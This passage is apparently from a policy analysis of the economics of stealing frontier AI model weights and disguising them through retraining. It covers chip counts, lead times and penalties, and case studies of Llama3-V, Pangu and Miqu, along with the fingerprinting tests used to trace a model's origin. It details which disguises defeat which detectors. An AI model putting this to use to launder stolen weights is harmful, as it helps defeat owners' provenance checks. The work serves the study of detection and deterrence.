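If the laboratory runs a public check on its disguised model and the check still identifies it, the laboratory can retrain the model again. The second round doubles T to 2.8 months, which leaves none of a three-month lead and either 49% or 24% of a 6.5-month lead.

A disguise may also fail without the thief knowing if the owner has secret prompts or a hidden mark. The thief's loss then depends on how soon the owner can prove the link. If the thief only sells access to the model, the owner may first need a court order to get the weights, which could take many months.

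With a three-month lead, the disguised product stays ahead of the alternatives for only 1.1 months, so the thief would probably have collected all of the remaining gain before the owner's case began. With a 6.5-month lead, it stays ahead for 4.6 months. If there is a 50% chance that the owner proves the theft two months after launch and forces the product off the market, the expected time ahead falls to 0.5 × 4.6 + 0.5 × 2, or 3.3 months. If the advantage is worth the same amount each month, the thief's expected share of the original gain falls from 71% to 51%.

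For short leads, losing the product deters the thief much less than the penalty that follows. With a 50% chance of exposure, the penalty would have to exceed the value of 2.2 months of the stolen advantage to make the three-month theft a loss, and 6.6 months for the longer one. Damages or a ban on selling in major markets could easily exceed that, because they would also affect the thief's legitimate products. They would be less of a deterrent to a company with no foreign customers and a sympathetic government.

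### Stealing every new model

Banerjee expects a thief to get only one chance, but a thief with lasting access to the owner's network could copy each new model as it appears and run the same laundering process on it.

Suppose the thief steals a new model every three months, each with a 6.5-month lead. Each disguised model stays ahead for 4.6 months, so the next one is ready before the last has lost its lead. If the size of the lead doesn't matter, the thief loses only the first 1.4 months of advantage. If a bigger lead is better, the thief keeps 62% of the advantage, compared with 50% for a single theft, because disguised models are 3.1 months ahead on average and undisguised ones would be 5 months ahead.

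With a three-month lead, repetition doesn't help because each disguised model falls behind before its successor is ready, so the shares stay at 37% and 13%. The thief would also spend 44 days out of every 91 on retraining, keeping a cluster of 20,000 chips busy nearly half the time.

### Cheaper computing and faster progress

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the large laboratory's cluster grew at that rate, it would have 50,000 H100-equivalents in a year and could finish the same retraining in about 18 days. The laboratory would then keep 64% of a constant three-month advantage and 41% of a shrinking one.

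Laundering may not get cheaper so quickly, for two reasons. Owners' models may also need more training, which would make them more expensive to retrain. And Chinese companies may not share fully in the growth. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that they owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled or rented chips, and that their share had been falling.

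Better training methods make it cheaper for a thief to distil a stolen model into a new network. They probably don't help much with retraining, because a method that teaches a model more from each token doesn't necessarily move its weights further from where they started. They also make the theft less useful, because other developers can match the stolen model sooner.

Faster progress shortens leads as well. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. If the pace doubled again and the open models stayed the same number of points behind, a 6.5-month lead would shrink to 3.25 months and a q of 0.5 would fall to 0.25. Training on the same number of chips would still take 1.4 months, so the laboratory would keep 49% of its gain instead of 71%, or 24% instead of 50%.

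### When the owner releases something better

A laboratory that sells the stolen model also competes with the owner. Suppose that two months after the theft, the owner releases a better model at a price the thief can't beat, and the customers leave at once. The disguised product will have been on the market for only 0.6 months, or 9% of a 6.5-month lead, while an undisguised one could have been on sale for the full two months.

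Owners may often be able to respond this quickly. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that Anthropic's published charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. Someone who stole Fable 5.2 in early December would therefore have taken a model that Anthropic had already surpassed. A thief who could choose between them would take the November model.

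An owner with a better model may not release it soon. Kaplan was replying to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that laboratories set common limits on capability and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. If an owner held back a better model for that reason, the stolen one would stay competitive for longer. And a state service that can't buy the owner's models, or doesn't trust them with its secrets, loses nothing when the owner releases a new one.

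### The assumptions that matter most

The table changes one assumption at a time, starting from the large laboratory with a three-month lead. That laboratory keeps 37% of the advantage if the advantage stays constant and 13% if it shrinks.

| Assumption | Bad for the thief | Gain left | Good for the thief | Gain left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone can check the model | Yes, as in the example | 37%, 13% | No | 100%, 100% |
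| Lead | 1.5 months | 0%, 0% | 10 months | 81%, 66% |
| Chips | 2,000 | 0%, 0% | 81,000 | 71%, 51% |
| Retraining needed, as a share of the original | 60% | 0%, 0% | 7.4% | 71%, 51% |
| Value of private use during laundering | None, as in the example | 37%, 13% | Half | 60%, 49% |
| Lost ability | 2.4 months | 0%, 0% | None | 53%, 28% |
| Utilisation | 20% | 0%, 0% | 60% | 51%, 26% |

The compute used to train the original matters too. A commenter on backslashN's post guesses that Anthropic's first Fable 5 model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times the figure used here. At that figure, retraining would take 132 days, longer than a three-month lead, and would leave only 26% or 7% of a 6.5-month lead.

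The gain from a three-month lead is zero under several ordinary assumptions, so the right-hand column is better for ranking those assumptions. Whether anyone can check the model matters most, because if nobody can, the thief doesn't need to spend anything on disguising it. An analyst should settle that question before estimating any training costs.

For a thief who does face a check, the length of the lead matters most. Knowing exactly how many chips the thief has is useful when the lead is short. Doubling the chips from 20,000 to 40,000 lets the thief keep 59% of a constant three-month lead instead of 37%, but only 88% of a ten-month lead instead of 81%.

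## Testing the estimate against known cases of disguised models

Several developers have passed off someone else's model as their own or faced accusations of doing so. None of the public cases involves a state that stole frontier weights. Most were disputes over credit for an open model, and in one a customer's employee leaked an old model.

The known cases also exclude every disguise that worked. Nobody knows how many there are, but there could be many. Bin Adil and Aamir count 2.9 million model repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights, and cite a finding that more than 60% of the models there have no parent model listed. Most of those developers probably have nothing to hide, but nobody routinely checks their models. The known cases were found because someone with the right skills happened to look.

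### Llama3-V, a copy with new variable names

On May 29, 2024, three developers, two of them Stanford undergraduates, announced Llama3-V, a model that works with images and text. According to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, they claimed it was comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4V and cost less than $500 to train.

Social media users soon noticed that its structure and code closely matched those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) reports that the Stanford developers had renamed some variables. But they had kept the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, and the special symbols that MiniCPM's developers had added to it.

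The strongest evidence came from Llama3-V's answers. Like MiniCPM, it could recognise characters on the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips, texts from China's Warring States period. MiniCPM's developers had spent months scanning and labelling the characters and had never published the data. Liu Zhiyuan, a Tsinghua professor on the MiniCPM team, said that the two models even made the same errors (SHINE, *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model*). Shared errors are better evidence than shared successes because a character can be misread in many ways but has only one correct reading.

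*Matrix-Driven Instant Review* (Zhang, 2025) describes the characters as the kind of secret keys that owners implant. But ModelBest seems to have collected them only to teach the model to read them, so they are closer to an unplanned fingerprint that was visible in the model's answers.

The team took its pages down, and the two Stanford students apologised on June 3. One of them, Siddharth Sharma, said the third developer had written the code and had not answered their requests for the training code or proof of originality, according to Yicai Global's *Stanford AI team says sorry for plagiarizing LLM code*.

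Renaming variables is far cheaper than any of the three priced routes, and it doesn't change the model's weights or answers. If the team had instead spent the whole $500 on retraining copied weights, it could have rented an H100 for 250 hours at $2 an hour, enough to train a model with 8 billion parameters on about 7 billion tokens. That is little more than 1% of the extra training that Code Llama received, and AWM still easily linked Code Llama to Llama 2.

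As the missing training code suggests, the estimates leave out the cost of forging training records. A developer who trained a model has code, logs and early versions of the weights. A thief who retrains or converts stolen weights has such records only for the last stage and would have to forge the rest. Distillation into a new network produces a genuine training history, but the thief would still have to explain where the teacher's outputs came from.

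### Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B

Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, on June 30, 2025. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused the company of building it from Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-14B. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) argued in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* that Huawei had expanded Qwen into a mixture of experts and trained it further.

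Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied this the next day. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), the lab said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei also said it had properly licensed and marked the open-source code it used. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub. An archived copy survived.

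The accusation rested on a simple statistic. Each layer of a language model has four attention matrices, called query, key, value and output. Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the numbers in each matrix, which measures how widely they spread. Following one type of matrix through all the layers gives a curve, so every model has four curves. They rescaled each curve to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and then compared the two models' curves:

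r = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_L b_L) / L

Here a and b are the rescaled values for the two models, and L is the number of layers. A result of 1 means the curves have exactly the same shape.

Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B scored an average of 0.927 (0.867 for query, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output). Most other pairs among the twelve models that Yoon and colleagues compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The feed-forward blocks of Pangu and Qwen also had very similar curves.

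### The record of the attention-statistics test

Unrelated models can also score high on this test, so a score of 0.927 is not decisive. Suppose the spread over four layers is 1, 2, 3 and 4 in one model and 2, 3, 5 and 6 in another. The correlation is 0.99, only because both curves rise with depth. Real models have dozens of layers, but if training tends to produce similar trends in all models, those layers provide much less evidence than the same number of independent measurements would.

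According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued for days about a score of 0.927, until someone compared it with the scores of unrelated models. Zeng and colleagues later made a more systematic comparison when they tested AWM. The table shows the share of related pairs that each method caught at a 1% false-alarm rate, with ten pairs for each kind of change.

| Change to the original model | Attention statistics | HuRef | AWM |
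|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Adding images or sound | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Expansion into a mixture of experts | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Pruning | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| Continued training | 30% | 50% | 100% |
| All 60 pairs | 75% | 87% | 100% |

With only 90 unrelated pairs, even one false alarm would push the rate above 1%, so the threshold has to be above the highest unrelated score. A quarter of the real descendants therefore scored no higher than the highest-scoring unrelated pair. The average descendant scored only 1.4 standard deviations above the unrelated average, compared with 303 for AWM.

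Results published in August 2026 were no better. In *Who Built This Model?*, independently trained models got high scores on the attention test but scored close to zero on AWM and HuRef. (*Who Built This Model?* (2026) calls the attention test "PDF", and *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) confirms that this is another name for the same method.)

HonestAGI accused Huawei of both expanding and retraining Qwen, so the relevant catch rates are 80% and 30%. If 0.927 is above the 1% threshold, such a score would be 30 to 80 times as likely for a descendant of this kind as for an unrelated model. That is useful evidence if the accuser tested only one suspect, but weaker evidence if they first searched many models for a match. But 0.927 may not be above the threshold. Yoon and colleagues themselves found correlations of up to 0.9 within the Qwen family, although some of those models may share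 an origin.

### A second test of the same two models

Zhang, of Tsinghua University, published much stronger evidence in August 2025. The test compares the embedding tables of Pangu and Qwen. The two models have different tokenizers, but 101,486 tokens, about two thirds of Pangu's vocabulary, appear in both.

Zhang calculated the rotation that best turns one model's rows for those tokens into the other's. Between unrelated models this rotation should look random. If one model is a copy, each dimension in one table should pair with a single dimension in the other, even if someone has changed their order. The strength of the best one-to-one pairing is a number c, and for tables with n dimensions the probability of a pairing that strong by chance is at most about

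p = n! × exp(−c²/2)

The factor n! accounts for the number of possible pairings. These tables have 5,120 dimensions, so the formula gives a probability below 1 only when c exceeds about 278. For Pangu and Qwen, c was 3,862 out of a maximum of 5,120, which makes p smaller than 10^(−3,000,000).

Zhang warns that rounding errors can greatly distort that exponent, but still expects the true value to be highly significant. The controls are reassuring, though there are few of them. The test found no link between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, or between small models trained on the same text from different random starting weights. It did link Llama 3.2 1B to its parent, Llama 3.1 8B, whereas AWM only narrowly separated the 1B model from unrelated models.

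The test can't show which model came first, so Zhang relies on the release dates. Pangu came out about nine months after Qwen, and Zhang concludes that Pangu reuses Qwen's weights. Huawei's denial came a month before Zhang's paper, so it doesn't address the result. Zeng and colleagues mention the dispute as a reason for developing AWM but didn't test the two models. Running AWM on them would take little compute and provide an independent check.

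If Zhang is right, Pangu is the most expensive known case of reuse. According to Huawei's technical report, Pangu was trained on 13 trillion tokens, or 72% of the 18 trillion that Alibaba used for Qwen2.5. With about 16 billion active parameters, that training takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about $1.75 million at the H100 rate used for the other estimates. Qwen2.5-Coder, the basis for the estimated price of one serious retraining attempt, was trained on only 31% as many tokens as Qwen2.5.

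Retraining the 10²⁶-FLOP frontier model with the same 72% of its original compute would take 105 days on 20,000 H100s and cost about $100 million. That delay would use up a three-month lead. With a lead of 6.5 months and half a month of lost ability, the thief would keep 39% of a constant advantage or 15% of a shrinking one, and a weight-level check could still identify the model. However, a report that misstated a model's origin could also misstate its number of training tokens, so the 72% figure may be wrong. A company that trains for that long is also probably trying mainly to improve the model, so the case is weak evidence of how well the same spending could hide a model's origin.

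Zhang lists the pair under "comprehensive obfuscation", a category that can include reordering a model's internal dimensions. Reordering costs almost nothing, but it doesn't affect the attention-statistics test, because the spread of the numbers in a matrix is the same in any order.

### Miqu, a leaked model that nobody disguised

Miqu is the closest of these cases to theft, because the weights left the owner's control without permission. In January 2024 a user called "miqudev" uploaded miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. The model scored so well on benchmarks that people began to guess where it came from.

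The clues to the model's origin were ordinary. The uploader had written little about the model except that it used the prompt template of the French company Mistral. Second State's *miqu-1-70b* adds that "mi" could stand for Mistral and "qu" for quantised, meaning stored with fewer digits per weight to save memory.

Six days after the upload, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked the file. In a post quoted in VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, he described it as a quantised and watermarked version of an old model. He didn't say in the quoted part whether the watermark had helped Mistral identify the file or the customer.

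Quantisation is cheap, but it does not disguise a model. When Bin Adil and Aamir compared a heavily quantised copy of Mistral-7B with the original, number by number, the similarity was 0.998, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape.

Outsiders couldn't have used such a comparison to trace Miqu to Mistral, because Mistral's copy was private. Mistral had trained the model from Meta's Llama 2, as Mensch said in The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. A weight-level check against public models might therefore have traced Miqu to Llama 2 but not to Mistral.

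### How soon the suspicions came

ModelBest confirmed the match with Llama3-V four days after the announcement, HonestAGI accused Huawei four days after Pangu's release, and Mistral confirmed the leak of Miqu after six days. The earlier example of a failed disguise assumed a 50% chance that the owner would prove the theft two months after launch. If the proof came after one week instead, the thief could expect to get 37% of a constant 6.5-month advantage, down from 51%.

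A week is probably too short for a careful thief, because the cases that come to light quickly are the easiest to find. The Pangu dispute shows that an accusation is not proof. A state or a large laboratory would probably also replace the owner's special symbols and prompt template, since this costs very little compared with retraining.

In the cases that relied on comparing weights, the public also had access to both models. Anyone could download Pangu and Qwen and compare them. Volunteers did the same with Reflection-70B, which its makers marketed in September 2024 as a breakthrough fine-tune, and Bin Adil and Aamir report that the weights didn't support the claims. With a stolen frontier model, only the owner has the original weights to compare. Outsiders would have to rely on the suspect model's answers and on traces the thief failed to remove, such as names, and the owner would have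 to decide whether to investigate.
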